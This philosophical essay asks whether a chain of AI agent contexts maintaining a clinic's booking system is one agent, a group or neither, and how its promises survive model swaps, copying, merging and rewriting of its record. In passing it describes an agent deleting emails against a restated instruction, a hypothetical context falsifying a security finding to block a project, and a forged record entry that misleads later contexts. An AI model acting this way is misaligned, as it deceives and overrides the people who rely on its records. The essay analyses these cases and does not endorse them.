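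Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing, but allows that there may be requirements on processes like reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at a time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that we need at least one diachronic norm, which is to fill in the details of our partial plans. A chain could break this norm. Its task list might include "improve the reminders", and thirty contexts in a row might each sensibly leave the details to the next because they have something more urgent to do.

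### Can a chain have a plan at all?

In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman extends his theory to institutions. According to Roth's (2023) review, an institution on this account has rules of procedure, and an output of those rules counts as the institution's intention if it then plays the right role, for example by leading people to find the means to carry it out and stopping them from pursuing conflicting aims. The institution needn't have a single reason for what it intends. A medical supply company can intend to send supplies abroad even if some of its staff want to relieve suffering and others want to keep a promise to donors.

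By this standard, the entry "Use design A" is the chain's intention only if it keeps contexts working on A and away from B. In the coin-tossing chain, it does neither. So that chain doesn't abandon its plans, because it never had any beyond the general one of building reminders. Some stability over time is part of having an intention.

Roth raises a difficulty about changing membership. For Bratman, an institution's rules exist because enough people share a policy of following them, and the norms of planning bind those people through their own intentions. Roth suggests that a new generation may be "coping with" the old institution instead of participating in it. Every context in a chain is a new generation, so context 2 might follow the entry about design A as a tenant follows the landlord's rules, unless its instructions lead it to adopt the plan as its own.

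Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, objects that Bratman has no adequate account of an institution's evidence or of the reasons for which it acts. We need both for a chain, because whether it should reconsider a plan depends on what it has learned. Suppose context 2 notices a serious flaw in design A and ends without recording it. Brown's example of a university department suggests that the chain doesn't have this evidence. If two members of the department know of misconduct and neither reports it, the department may have no evidence of it, however good its procedures are. But an institution's evidence can't simply be whatever its procedures admit. An oil company could then avoid having evidence of climate change by refusing to consider it, and a harness that deleted all fault reports would make it reasonable for the chain to keep a broken design.

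Brown also warns that the reason an institution records may not be the one it acted on. A company may announce that it is protecting birds when its aim is profit. Similarly, if a context writes "We chose A because it is easier to repair" but chose A for some other reason, a later context that relied on the note would reconsider the plan at the wrong times.

### What group agency needs

Hedden's claim is about what each context ought to think and do, while List and Pettit's standards are about what a whole system has to be like to count as an agent. A system can therefore do badly by List and Pettit's standards even if each context does what it ought to. If their table-top robot forever rolls towards one fallen cylinder and then turns back towards another, it is a poor agent, because its goal is to set cylinders upright and it never does. We can see this without claiming that it breaks a norm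 at any moment.

So group agency requires the chain's judgments and plans to stay consistent over time reliably enough for it to achieve its goals, and to change when the evidence changes. It doesn't require contexts to respect past decisions for their own sake. A chain can meet the requirement because its contexts follow earlier plans, because they have information about how much work remains, or because the harness blocks pointless switches, but shared habit alone isn't enough.

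Context 20 has a present reason to keep even the promise to the manager, because the promise is in the record and her payroll still depends on it. That reason holds whether or not context 20 is the same agent as context 3.

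## Is the chain a group of agents, one agent or neither?

Context 20 may have its own reason to keep the promise to the clinic's manager, but if the export columns change anyway, she will want to know who broke the promise. The answer depends on how many agents have worked on the booking system in thirty days. If contexts are members of a group agent, there have been thirty-one agents, counting the thirty contexts and the chain they make up. On the philosopher Carol Rovane's theory, there could have been just one, with the contexts as stretches of its life. A sceptic would count thirty agents that each lasted a day, or perhaps only the model, and treat "the chain" as a figure of speech.

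### Members who never meet

People who act together usually share an intention. Townsend sets out the four conditions that List and Pettit use for a *joint intention*:

- Each person intends that they together promote some purpose.
- Each intends to play their part in it.
- Each forms these intentions because they believe that the others have formed similar ones.
- All of this is a matter of common awareness, so each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

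A joint intention consists entirely of individuals' attitudes. Three friends can jointly intend to cook dinner without there being a fourth agent that intends it.

Context 12 could meet the first two conditions, since it can read in the task list what the work is for and which part is left to do. The other two are harder to meet. When context 12 starts, context 11 has already formed its intention and written it down, but context 13 doesn't exist yet. Context 1 had no predecessors, so it could only expect others to form the intention later. It could write a note on the assumption that somebody would read it, and context 12 can see that it assumed this, but context 1 never found out that it was right. On a strict reading of the conditions, the contexts therefore have no joint intention. If a well-founded expectation about the others is enough, they do have one, and so do foresters who plant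 oaks for their successors to fell.

A group agent may not need a joint intention. Pettit argues that acting together isn't enough to make a group agent, and the ant colonies he counts as group agents suggest that a group can be an agent even if its members aren't agents, don't share an intention and don't acquiesce. These features of the members determine what kind of group it is. Context 23 was probably an agent by the modest standard that List and Pettit's robot meets, which makes it more like an employee than an ant. It had the goal of finding out whether the hosting company could cope with demand, and it ran a test to find out.

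But employees have colleagues they can argue and bargain with. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, reserves the word "social" for relations among reflective agents who recognise one another as such. In that sense, the relations between contexts in the chain are hardly social. Context 20 can recognise context 3 as the one that made a promise, but context 3 could think of context 20 only as whoever came next. If context 20 thinks the promise was foolish, it can't argue or bargain with context 3.

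The chain also depends more on its shared record than a human group does. Pettit notes that a human group has no memory of its own, though it can register what its members remember. A firm that lost its files could rebuild many of them by asking the staff. A chain that lost its record couldn't do this, because no context remembers anything from the day before.

### A group that somebody else designed

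Pettit sets aside groups that a planner organises from outside, but nearly every chain is organised this way. The model's developer gave the contexts their habits and values, an engineer wrote the harness, and the manager sets the goals.

Outside design would matter if it meant the chain only appeared to make its own decisions. In his earlier work, Pettit considers the objection that a system might behave like an intentional subject because of "remote control or advance rigging" and not because of its own organisation. He dismisses this for human groups, which clearly form their judgments internally, but for a chain we have to check. If the engineer read the record every night and rewrote the bad decisions, the good judgment would be hers. If the harness held a stored answer to every request the manager could make, the chain wouldn't be deciding anything. The clinic's harness does neither.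 It makes a context look up related decisions, but it doesn't determine what those decisions are or which of them should be given up.

A group can be an agent even if an outsider sets its brief. Pettit's examples of groups that face the discursive dilemma include trusts that must follow their instructions and committees that an external authority has told to award a prize only on certain grounds. Such a committee can't change those grounds, but it still decides who wins.

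The chain resembles the prize committee more than the worker-owned company, because its contexts can't change the procedure. If they find that the harness leaves old promises out of their input, they can only report this to the engineer. Their lack of control makes little difference to whether the chain is an agent, but it matters a good deal to whom the manager should blame. If a context breaks a promise that the harness left out of its input, she should complain to the engineer.

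### When members resist

Pettit, in *Akrasia, collective and individual*, draws on Plato's comparison between the constitution of a city and the constitution of the soul to explain *akrasia*, or lack of self-control. A person shows it when she judges that she should stop drinking but pours another glass. Something similar can happen in a group when its procedures commit it to a course of action and its members resist. The worker-owned company could fail in this way. Suppose its votes on the premises commit it to giving up the pay rise, even though all three workers oppose giving it up. Each might then find a reason not to sign the forms, and the company would fail to act on its own judgment even though nobody had changed a vote.

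For a chain to be akratic in this way, its contexts would need views of their own that could conflict with the chain's. A context can break a rule without having such views. Suppose the clinic wants the dates in its exports to start with the day, and a context starts them with the year. The context might disagree with the rule, or it might have lost track of it and done what the model usually does, and the dates would look the same either way. An engineer could learn more by showing the context the rule just before it writes the dates and asking it to restate the rule. This should prevent most lapses of attention but leave any disagreement in place. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent still deleted emails in some sessions after the researchers restated the user's instruction. This doesn't prove that the agent resisted the instruction, because a misleading summary may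 have confused it.

In a clearer case, the manager might tell the chain to sell patients' phone numbers to an advertiser, and a context might well refuse. Its objection would come from its training rather than the record, so it would be judging the chain's aims by standards independent of those aims. But the refusal might achieve very little. The harness can start another context from the same handoff note, and the new context won't know about the refusal unless it's in the log. A human who walks out of a group, by contrast, takes her knowledge and skills with her, and the other members notice.

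We can't tell from akrasia alone whether the chain is a group or one agent, because Plato's comparison works in both directions, and a single person can also be pulled two ways. A context's response when it notices that it has departed from a rule is better evidence. If it treats the departure as its own mistake and corrects it, this looks like a lapse by one agent. If it defends what it did and records an objection, it looks more like a group member who has lost a vote.

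### One agent and no society

Most philosophers who believe in group agents assume that the members remain separate agents. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, denies this. She starts from the claim that, to be rational, any individual must work out what it would be best to do in light of everything it thinks. This involves at least resolving conflicts among its attitudes, identifying its options, and working out what its thoughts together imply. An agent's *deliberative point of view* is the set of thoughts it has to take into account together.

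On this account, an agent is just a body of thoughts and actions related in such a way that they fall together under a commitment to rational unity. They may fill one human life or be spread over many. They may also fill only part of a life, as when a teenager deliberates from one point of view in her traditional immigrant home and from quite another at an elite New York high school.

Rovane's main example of the last kind is her own philosophy department, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. She wanted no requirements beyond the dissertation. Different colleagues wanted foreign languages, logic, history or examinations. If they had voted on each requirement, they might have ended up with an incoherent set, and the director of graduate studies could only have told students that a majority had voted for each one, for different reasons. The alternative was to pool everyone's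 considerations and work out what followed from all of them together. For example, a language requirement may be useless unless the standard is high, but a high standard takes time away from philosophy. If that counts against languages, the department has to ask whether it also counts against logic. Professors who reason this way are reasoning from the department's point of view, which includes considerations that some of them would dismiss if deciding alone.

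Her argument against List and Pettit follows from this case:

1. If a group really is an agent, its thoughts and actions proceed from the group's point of view.
2. Those thoughts occur in the lives of its members.
3. A thought that belongs to the group's point of view does not belong to a member's own.
4. So each member's own point of view is smaller than a whole human life.

List and Pettit hold that some groups are agents and that every human member remains, by nature, one whole agent. Rovane thinks these two claims are incompatible. She calls the splitting of a life between points of view *rational fragmentation* and doesn't regard it as a misfortune.

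Contexts seem to fit this account better than professors do. A professor has a family, a political outlook and views about her colleagues, so a large part of her life lies outside the department. Almost everything context 20 thinks about is the booking system. If those thoughts belong to the chain, little is left to make up a second agent. When context 14 objects to the rule about universal time, its objection is just one more consideration for the chain to weigh.

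The chain also resembles Rovane's account of how a single human comes to have a lasting point of view. Children at first act on whatever impulse they have at the moment. They start to deliberate over longer periods when they take up projects, such as building or saving for something, because they then have to consider what they have already done and what they still need to do. A context that opens a half-finished task list is in much the same position.

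### Whose promise was it?

On this view, unity requires a commitment to the shared record as well as the record itself. Rovane distinguishes a commitment from a tendency to behave in a certain way. I can be committed to something that I regularly fail to do, as long as I think I ought to do it and criticise myself when I don't. This is more demanding than List and Pettit's view, on which it would be enough for the chain's states to play the right role in what it does.

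Rovane also holds that rationality requires me to take other people's commitments into account only if my own commitments require it. This gives her a way to count the agents in a chain. Hedden's ideal context treats a handoff note as testimony from somebody who may know more than it does. If context 20 treats the promise to the manager this way, as a fact about what context 3 said, the two are separate agents. If it regards itself as already bound by the promise, and treats a failure to keep it as its own failure, they are parts of one agent, though the log could be the same in both cases.

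Whether a context takes responsibility for earlier work is better evidence of whether the chain is one agent than what the context calls itself, since a model can write "I promised" as easily as "the previous agent promised". In the experiments by Menon and colleagues, several models that took over an investment fund applied the current goal to new purchases but kept their predecessor's unsuitable shares, as if the old portfolio were someone else's responsibility. That counts against treating the successive runs as one agent, although people neglect their own past mistakes too.

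Rovane discusses a group whose members all reason identically. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined citizens choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would turn out to be, so that each could stand in for everyone. Rovane regards this as a limiting case of group agency at best, because the group's point of view is no different from each member's. The same would be true of a chain if shared weights made all thirty contexts reason in the same way. By this reasoning, a chain has a point of view of its own only where the record combines what different contexts found out, such as the results of a traffic test, the terms of a contract and a patient's complaint.

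The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, shows what this takes. General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted that they meet, because they could understand their results only by considering them together. He also told them not to arrive with conclusions they meant to defend. A chain whose handoff notes contain conclusions without the findings behind them is closer to the separate teams Groves wanted.

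### Can one thought belong to two agents?

List and Pettit's best reply is to reject the third step of Rovane's argument. When she weighs the language requirement in a meeting, she helps the department to deliberate, but she has also decided to do this for her own reasons. She says she thinks it is better for the department to exist, to reason instead of voting, and not to have a dictator. Those reasons cover what she does in the meeting, so her point of view seems to include her work for the department, and one piece of thinking can belong to both her and the department.

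Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists came to object to building a bomb, and a number of them felt they had to leave. A physicist deciding whether to leave had to weigh the work against his conscience, which he could do only if both were part of one deliberation. Rovane anticipates this example and replies that people who resign to avoid sharing the guilt often leave the group free to carry on, and that looking for guilty members can distract us from holding the group itself responsible. Both points are fair, but they concern blame and don't show that the physicist making up his mind is less than a whole agent.

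The reply is persuasive for people but much less so for contexts. Context 20 has no life outside the chain in which it could have decided to take part. Most of its reasons for working on the exports come from its instructions and the record, but it also has values from training, which might lead it to refuse to sell the phone numbers. In refusing, it would judge the chain from a standpoint that isn't the chain's, and it would be reasonable to count the context and the chain as two agents. When the context is just fixing exports and treats the record's commitments as its own, counting a second agent adds nothing.

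In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume compared the soul to a republic, which can remain the same republic while its members and even its laws change. He thought a mind was a series of perceptions that cause one another, with no separate self that has them. If he was right, human minds have no lasting part either. But causal links are not enough to make an agent, since the events in a riot also cause one another. To be an agent, the chain must also hold its thoughts to some standard of consistency, as Rovane requires.

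### Who makes the agent?

Rovane and Pettit agree that group agents have to be made. Townsend asks who could make one, and finds the same difficulty in Hegel's question about who is to write a people's constitution. If the people writing it are just a collection of individuals, they lack the unity that a constitution presupposes. If they already form a people, they have a constitution, even if nobody has written it down. Similarly, a collection that isn't yet an agent seems unable to start reasoning as one, and a group that can already do so doesn't need to become an agent.

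Pettit answers that the members set up the group's procedures by acting jointly, which requires only their individual intentions. Townsend replies that nobody can intend to take part in a group's reasoning in the way required, because in that role a person no longer acts as an agent in her own right. He compares this to the case of a man who hopes to discover by pure accident that his partner is having an affair. The man can want to discover it that way, but he can't intend to, because anything he did to bring about the discovery would mean that it wasn't an accident.

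The comparison between planning a committee's reasoning and planning an accident is not very convincing, because only planning an accident defeats the purpose. For example, a juror can promise on Monday to ignore what she has read in the newspapers, and deliberately ignore it on Tuesday while the jury reaches its verdict.

The objection is even weaker against a chain, because an engineer can supply the procedure. But suppose she supplies nothing, and context 1 finds an empty folder and writes a rule that later contexts must check new decisions against old ones. Context 1 can do this as an agent that lasts for a day, and its agency doesn't depend on a chain that doesn't exist yet. Whether the chain then becomes an agent depends on whether later contexts follow the rule. Rovane gives a similar answer to the worry that some original agent must come before all the others. She says that human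 beings are born with a capacity to deliberate, and that a particular point of view forms as they use it. A model gets such a capacity from its training.

Townsend himself tentatively suggests that other people's recognition helps to make a group an agent. He mentions the idea that people become trustworthy partly because others trust them. Similarly, if the clinic's manager holds the chain to its promise and her complaint goes into the log, later contexts will read that the clinic expects the chain to keep its word, and they may take more care. But her attitude can affect later contexts only through the log, so a complaint that nobody logs changes nothing after the current context ends. She might also take a chain for a reliable partner just because its messages are polite. Recognition can help to make a chain an agent, but it isn't enough if the chain is unreliable.

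### Does the current context explain everything?

The sceptic thinks we can explain what happens without mentioning the chain. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held a similar view about human groups. According to Pettit, Quinton thought that saying a group believes something is only an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. Pettit replies that a group can hold a judgment that all its members reject, as the worker-owned company does when it decides to give up the pay rise.

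We can build the same case for a chain. Suppose the clinic will offer video appointments if, and only if, enough patients want them, the video tool is secure and the doctors have time. Contexts 26, 27 and 28 each check one condition, and a small program in the harness derives the conclusion from their results. The table shows how each context would answer if it judged the whole question alone. The condition each one checked is in bold.

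| | Patients want it | Tool is secure | Doctors have time | Offer video? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 26 | **yes** | no | yes | no |
| Context 27 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Context 28 | no | yes | **yes** | no |
| Context 29 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Record | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Context 29 gets the job of building the video appointments. Suppose it reads the findings in the record and still doubts that the doctors have time, because the timetable that context 28 relied on looks optimistic. If the findings persuaded it, it would agree with the chain and the case would prove nothing. Context 29 has no new evidence, and the clinic's rule is that a finding stands until someone does. It therefore records its doubt and builds the appointments.

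Quinton's account doesn't fit this chain, because no context thinks that the clinic should offer video appointments, yet the chain is committed to offering them and acts accordingly. We can't explain the commitment by pointing to the model either, since the same model is working for thousands of other customers who have no interest in video. Pettit would also say that counting the chain as well as its contexts isn't double counting, because a group can't exist without members but is a separate centre at which attitudes form.

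The sceptic has a better argument, which is that we can explain every step without mentioning the chain. Context 29 wants to follow the clinic's rule, three earlier contexts supplied the findings, and a program combined them. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) raises a problem of this kind for List and Pettit. They argue that because groups must often believe what few of their members believe, facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. The paper argues that this conclusion doesn't follow.

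In the video case, knowing that all four contexts would vote against video doesn't tell us what the chain holds. If context 27 had found a security flaw, the answer in the record would be no, and all four contexts would still vote no. But anyone who knows the three findings and the rule can quickly work out the chain's view. An engineer can do this much more easily than a sociologist studying a company, because she can read everything the contexts read and run them again.

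The chain's agency is probably redundant for somebody with complete information, but that doesn't make it unreal. A full description of the circuits in List and Pettit's robot would predict all its movements without mentioning cylinders or goals, and they still count the robot as an agent. A single context could be described in the same way, because the software produces its text one token at a time, and each step depends only on the weights and the text so far. A decision that context 29 makes in the morning can affect what it does in the afternoon only through that text. The steps within a context are therefore related to one another much as contexts are in a chain, so a sceptic who accepts that context 29 is an agent needs some reason not to accept that the chain is one too.

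One reason might be that a context is better integrated than a chain. All of a context's text is available at every step until compaction, whereas most of a chain's commitments are out of view most of the time. This difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as the harness gets better at showing each context the commitments its next decision depends on. The sceptic is right about a chain with a poor harness, where each context does whatever it thinks best and overwrites the record. Even Pettit would call it redundant to speak of a group agent there, as he does when one spokesperson decides everything.

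Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is merely a fiction. Group agency would be hard to dismiss as a fiction if treating a group as an agent helped us predict what the group will do. But Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often have an incentive to misreport their beliefs on some questions so that the group will reach the conclusion they want on a question they care about more. The group may then form false beliefs, and Moen argues that treating it as an agent won't help us explain or predict its behaviour.

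Suppose context 27 thinks video appointments are a bad idea. It finds that the video tool is secure but records that it isn't, to stop the project. If we treat the chain as an agent that rejects the tool because of security, we will expect it to change its mind when the toolmaker issues a fix. If the later contexts are honest, it will, and our description will have predicted this despite the lie. But contexts with the same weights may share context 27's dislike of video appointments. If they do, each fix would only lead to a new objection, and the manager would predict the next objection better from the model's preferences than from the record.

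## When is it still the same agent?

If the clinic's chain is an agent, the manager can hold it to the promise of a week's notice only if today's chain made that promise, or at least answers for whoever did. Governments raise the same problem. Huls points out in *Dissertation Summary* that if today's United States government couldn't be the one that existed last year, we could hardly blame it for what happened then, or say it owes anyone anything as a result.

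The chain's identity would be in doubt if the clinic replaced the model, copied the record so that two chains continued from it, merged two chains, or found that somebody had rewritten the record. Philosophers have studied similar changes in committees, bands and states.

### An ordinary night

Context 20 finishes in the evening and context 21 starts the next morning, so the chain has no members overnight. Costigan (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that an organised group can persist without members. Suppose all the players in a university's basketball team graduate in the same spring. The team has no players over the summer, but it still has a coach, and the next players already plan to join. If the university instead disbanded the team and founded it again later, the team would stop existing in between. The chain at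 night is more like the team in summer, since the record and the harness are ready for the next context. But Pagano (2023) describes a minority of philosophers who think a group just is its members. On their view, it is hard to see what would be left of the chain overnight.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* sets five conditions for an AI system to remain the same conversational partner: memory that prioritizes important facts, goals that persist under pressure, self-correction that lasts, a stable voice and set of opinions, and a stable role. Each condition is necessary, but none is sufficient on its own. The memory condition, for example, requires that a food allergy the user mentions in one session affect the meals the system suggests four sessions later, without a reminder.

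That demand is reasonable, but the test also requires earlier commitments to constrain later behaviour beyond what the current prompt supplies. Under the test, notes that software puts back into the prompt don't count, because they are "retrieval without retention", like rereading a diary every few seconds. The clinic's chain passes on its commitments through such notes, so it would probably fail. The test leaves open whether a future system without a lasting internal state could pass.

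This stricter demand suits a single conversational partner better than a group. If a pharmacy's staff always check a customer's file for allergies before filling her prescription, the pharmacy keeps its commitment to her safety even if nobody on duty has met her. It would fail her if staff could skip the file, just as the chain would fail the manager if context 20 could change the exports without seeing the promise.

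A harness can also constrain a context by means other than its prompt, such as blocking changes to the export format. The test treats such a block as an external screen, which is fair if the agent is the model. But if the agent is the chain, the block is no more external to it than a rule that two people must sign every cheque is to a company.

### Replacing the model

Suppose the clinic switches to another company's model and keeps the record. Many philosophers think an organised group is a structure of connected positions that its members fill. On a simple version of this view, a group can survive replacing its members but not changing its structure. In *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, Lasagni (2022) argues that a group sometimes can't survive a change of members and sometimes can survive a change of structure.

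Some structures require a particular person. The band Florence and the Machine has changed its musicians, but it probably couldn't replace its singer, Florence Welch. A structure can also change within limits set by its *grounds*, the social facts it depends on, such as a charter, a contract or a shared practice. Lasagni imagines a committee that switches from majority voting to unanimity. It is still the same committee if its charter allows either method, but it is a new one if the charter forbids unanimity and gives the members no power to change the rule.

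By this reasoning, the clinic's chain survives the switch, because the new model's contexts fill the same positions as the old ones. The chain would not survive if the grounds required the old model, as they might if the clinic's contract with its insurer named that model. The contexts after the switch would then form a new chain with the old chain's record.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* also allows an agent to survive a change of model, but it relies on traceable versions of what the agent keeps. It represents an agent at time t as P = (I, M, B). I is a stored identity, such as a name, relationships and values. M is memory, including unfinished work, and B is the "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. Changing the model, harness, server or chat channel is a *migration*, and it must satisfy:

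> v_I(t+1) = v_I(t)
>
> v_M(t) ≼ v_M(t+1)
>
> v_B(t+1) = v_B(t)

Here v is a version. The identity and body stay at the same version, while the memory may grow as long as an auditor could trace it back to the earlier memory. Any other change to the identity, body or memory needs separate authorisation.

Migration differs from three other operations. A *restart* starts the program again in the same setting. *Replication* runs the same saved state in two places at once. *Descent* creates a new agent with its own identity and private memory. For a migration to be valid, six invariants must hold:

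- **Identity and lineage.** The agent keeps its stored identity and a traceable history. Changing the identity requires a declared procedure.
- **Memory.** Memory and unfinished work continue from what came before, and nobody silently resets them.
- **Body.** The agent runs the same version of its code and policies, unless somebody separately approves a new one.
- **Authority.** Among the runs that follow the rules, at most one can act for the agent.
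- **Capability.** Any gain or loss of abilities is visible, and nobody mistakes it for a change of identity.
- **Self-description.** The name of a model, server or account doesn't replace the agent's own.

The invariants for memory and authority matter most to the clinic's manager, because they mean that her promise is passed on to the new model and that no second chain is free to break it.

In one trial, an agent switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 and to a different harness. Its identity, memory, body version and the numbers of 22 past tasks stayed the same. The agent had no unfinished task during the switch, and the trial didn't measure whether the two models behave alike. So the new model had access to the old commitments, but we don't know whether it would have kept them.

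Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, defines continuity by behaviour instead. Let B(A, t) be the probabilities of agent A's possible responses to each input at time t. The agent is continuous between t and t′ if

> D_KL(B(A, t) ‖ B(A, t′)) < ε

where D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and ε is a small threshold.

This definition is a poor guide to which commitments carry over. A new model might keep every promise and still fail because it words its answers differently. The chain might pass easily even if somebody deleted the promise to the manager, since that promise affects its responses to very few inputs. Small changes can also add up, so that context 30 differs greatly from context 1 even though each context stayed within the threshold of the one before. Each context would then count as continuous with the next, but the last would not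 count as continuous with the first, which is impossible if continuity means identity.

### Copying the record

Suppose the clinic gives each of its two sites its own chain. The engineer copies the record after context 30, and two chains, North and South, continue from it. Both have the promise to the manager and an open task from context 29, which promised a patient a $40 refund.

Jansen (2007) argues in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities* that two later groups can't both be identical with one earlier group. If North and South were both the original chain, they would be the same chain. But they are two chains, which may soon disagree. So at most one of them is the original, and the copied files give no reason to choose either over the other.

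According to Huls, the philosopher August Faller thinks cases where groups split or merge are a problem for *endurance* theories, on which a group is wholly present whenever it exists. Companies and churches do split and merge, so we can't dismiss these cases as hypothetical.

We could instead think of a group as stretched out through time, with a different part on each day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004) calls this the worm theory. On this theory, North and South share their first thirty days, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. But that means two chains already existed on day 3, when a single context made a single promise. Faller finds it implausible that two groups were in the same place before they split.

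Faller prefers *stage theory*, on which a group's name refers to a brief stage of the group, and to different stages at different times. What the group did in the past depends on what its earlier *counterparts* did, which are the earlier stages that have the right causal relations to the present one. When the manager tells North "You promised me a week's notice", "you" refers to North's present stage. This is true because the stage on day 3 made the promise and is a counterpart of the present one. She can truly say the same to South. On this view, there was one chain on day 3 and there are two now. Jansen's argument doesn't apply, because two stages can share an earlier counterpart without being identical.

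Wilhelm (2020), in *The Stage Theory of Groups*, uses the same name for a different view, on which a group is the sum of its stages. Huls defends endurance and argues that anyone who thinks groups have parts spread through time must either accept that you belong to a group with all the ancient Egyptians or give up their preferred answer to some puzzles about vagueness. A similar case for chains would be a "chain" made up of the clinic's first ten days and some bank's last twenty. A stage theorist could allow that such a thing exists but deny that the clinic's promises pass to the bank, because the bank's contexts received nothing from the clinic's record.

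Stage theory explains how both chains can be bound, but it doesn't settle how many refunds the patient should get. If each chain pays what it owes, she receives $80 in total. The promise to the manager is easier to share, because each chain can wait until the manager has had a week's notice before changing its own exports. A promise not to do something can usually bind every copy, but only one chain should carry out a promise to do something once, and the other chain needs to know that this has happened.

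In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, copying an agent's memory doesn't copy its authority. The people who control the agent decide which copy may continue as the agent. The agent can help with the checks, but it can't appoint its own successor unless those people have deliberately delegated that power. If they choose North, North pays the refund, and South is either a replica that must coordinate with North or a descendant with its own identity.

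But authority to act doesn't determine who owes what. Suppose the engineer made both chains descendants and gave each a new name and an empty list of promises. No chain would then count as the one that made the promise, but the manager's payroll program would still read the export files. The manager would rightly object, as a creditor would if a company tried to escape its debts by reopening under another name.

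Jansen thinks groups can partly decide what counts as their past. Poland lost its independence in 1795 and regained it in 1918 with a different territory, population and constitution. The Poles chose to re-establish the old state rather than found a new one. After the Second World War, West Germany accepted some continuity with the German Reich and treated the Nazi crimes as part of its moral heritage, while East Germany regarded itself as a new state. A group can also become an earlier group's *successor in title*, taking over its rights and liabilities without claiming to be the same group.

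Others can limit this choice. The two German states couldn't have arranged their relation to the Reich as they did without the victorious Allies' consent. A chain has even less freedom, because the clinic and the engineer make most of these decisions for it. It would be reasonable to give most weight to the people the chain has obligations to, since otherwise a chain with many obligations could escape them by deciding that it was new.

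### Merging two chains

Two months later, the clinic wants a single system again, and the engineer merges North and South. If each has made forty decisions since the split, there are 1,600 pairs with one decision from each side, and any of them might conflict. Three conflicts need different treatment:

- North found that the video tool fails on older phones, and South found that it works on all of them. The merged chain should compare the tests and run another if necessary.
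- North still stores times in universal time, and South switched to local time for a health office. Somebody with authority over the rule has to choose.
- North promised the manager not to change the export format before April, and South promised the accountant a new tax column in March. The merged chain has to ask one of them to release it, and own up if neither will.

By Jansen's reasoning, the merged chain can't be identical with both North and South, because North and South would then be identical with each other. It could be North with a larger record, or it could be a new chain. Lasagni's view suggests checking whether North's rules allow it to absorb another chain. Stage theory doesn't require this choice, since stages of both chains can be counterparts of the merged one.

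All three views allow both promises to carry over. Even if the merged chain is identical with North alone, it can be South's successor in title. Jansen compares a successor in title to an heir, who must be a different person from the one who died but takes over that person's rights and liabilities. So a later agent can be bound by an earlier agent's commitment because it has taken that agent's place, even if it isn't the same agent.

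*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* leaves open how to merge conflicting memories. Its invariants can show that both memories are genuine, but can't determine which promise to break when the memories record conflicting ones.

### Rewriting the record

If the manager shortens the notice period to three days and a context records the change, the promise changes because she has agreed to it. But the engineer might instead delete the promise to save space, without asking her.

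Jansen imagines a couple, Adam and Eve, who take their marriage vows a few seconds before a cosmic event erases everyone's memory of the past hour and every document about it. Jansen argues that they are still married, because an obligation doesn't depend on anyone remembering it. If Adam forgets his promise to care for Eve, we can criticise him both for forgetting and for not caring for her.

So the deleted promise still binds the chain. Context 31 can't be blamed for changing the export columns without notice if it had no way to know about the promise. But the chain has broken its promise, and the manager is entitled to an apology and a repair. A forged entry can instead lead the chain to act on a promise nobody made. If an intruder writes that the clinic has promised a supplier exclusive business, later contexts may turn other suppliers away.

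Jansen also limits how far the chain can reinterpret its past. A group may have some choice over whether an earlier period belongs to its own history or to a predecessor's, but not over what happened in that period. Editing the log therefore doesn't undo what context 3 told the manager.

Lasagni's account is less convincing when the rewriting changes the chain's structure. Suppose that under the chain's rules only the manager can change how it approves decisions, but the engineer secretly changes this. Since the grounds forbid the change, the account implies that a new chain has replaced the old one. That would let a group escape its commitments by breaking its own rules. A company that held an illegal vote to change its constitution would still owe its suppliers, and a court would be more likely to cancel the vote than to decide that the company no longer existed.

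*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* allows authorised repairs to memory but not silent resets. The deletion would break the paper's invariant for memory, so the engineer should restore the missing entry. An append-only log like the one in Managed Agents helps here, because it keeps the original promise even if a later summary leaves it out. *The Narrative Continuity Test* requires a system to announce and explain any change to its earlier positions. A context that found the deletion could then tell the manager what had happened to the promise made to her.

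If the engineer replaced the whole record with another clinic's and kept only the chain's name, hardly anything would connect the new contexts to the old ones. It would be natural to say that the old chain had ended, but the clinic would still have to find somebody to keep the promises the chain had made.

### Who answers for the promise?

The accounts disagree most about copies and mergers. The entries below extend them to cases that they mostly don't discuss.

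| | Model replaced | Record copied | Chains merged | Record rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and its grounds | Same chain, unless the rules require the old model | Structure alone can't choose between the copies | Depends on whether the rules allow a merger | Same chain if its structure stays within the rules |
| Stage theory | Same chain | Both chains made the earlier promises | The merged chain made both sides' promises | Same chain if enough still links it to the past |
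| The group's own decision | Usually the same chain | At most one is the original | Identical with at most one, but can succeed both | Deleted promises still bind |
| Lineage and authority | Same agent if the six invariants hold | Only one may act alone for the agent | Left open | Same agent if the change is an authorised repair |
| Narrative continuity | Probably not the same partner | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

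People outside the chain may not need to settle these disagreements. *The Narrative Continuity Test* describes the case of Jake Moffatt, who used Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 to arrange a trip after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him to book at once and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars.

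The patient waiting for $40 is in a similar position. The clinic owes her the money whether North, South or a merged chain sends it, and whether or not any of them is the chain that promised it. But the clinic has to decide which chain will pay, and that chain needs the promise in its record.
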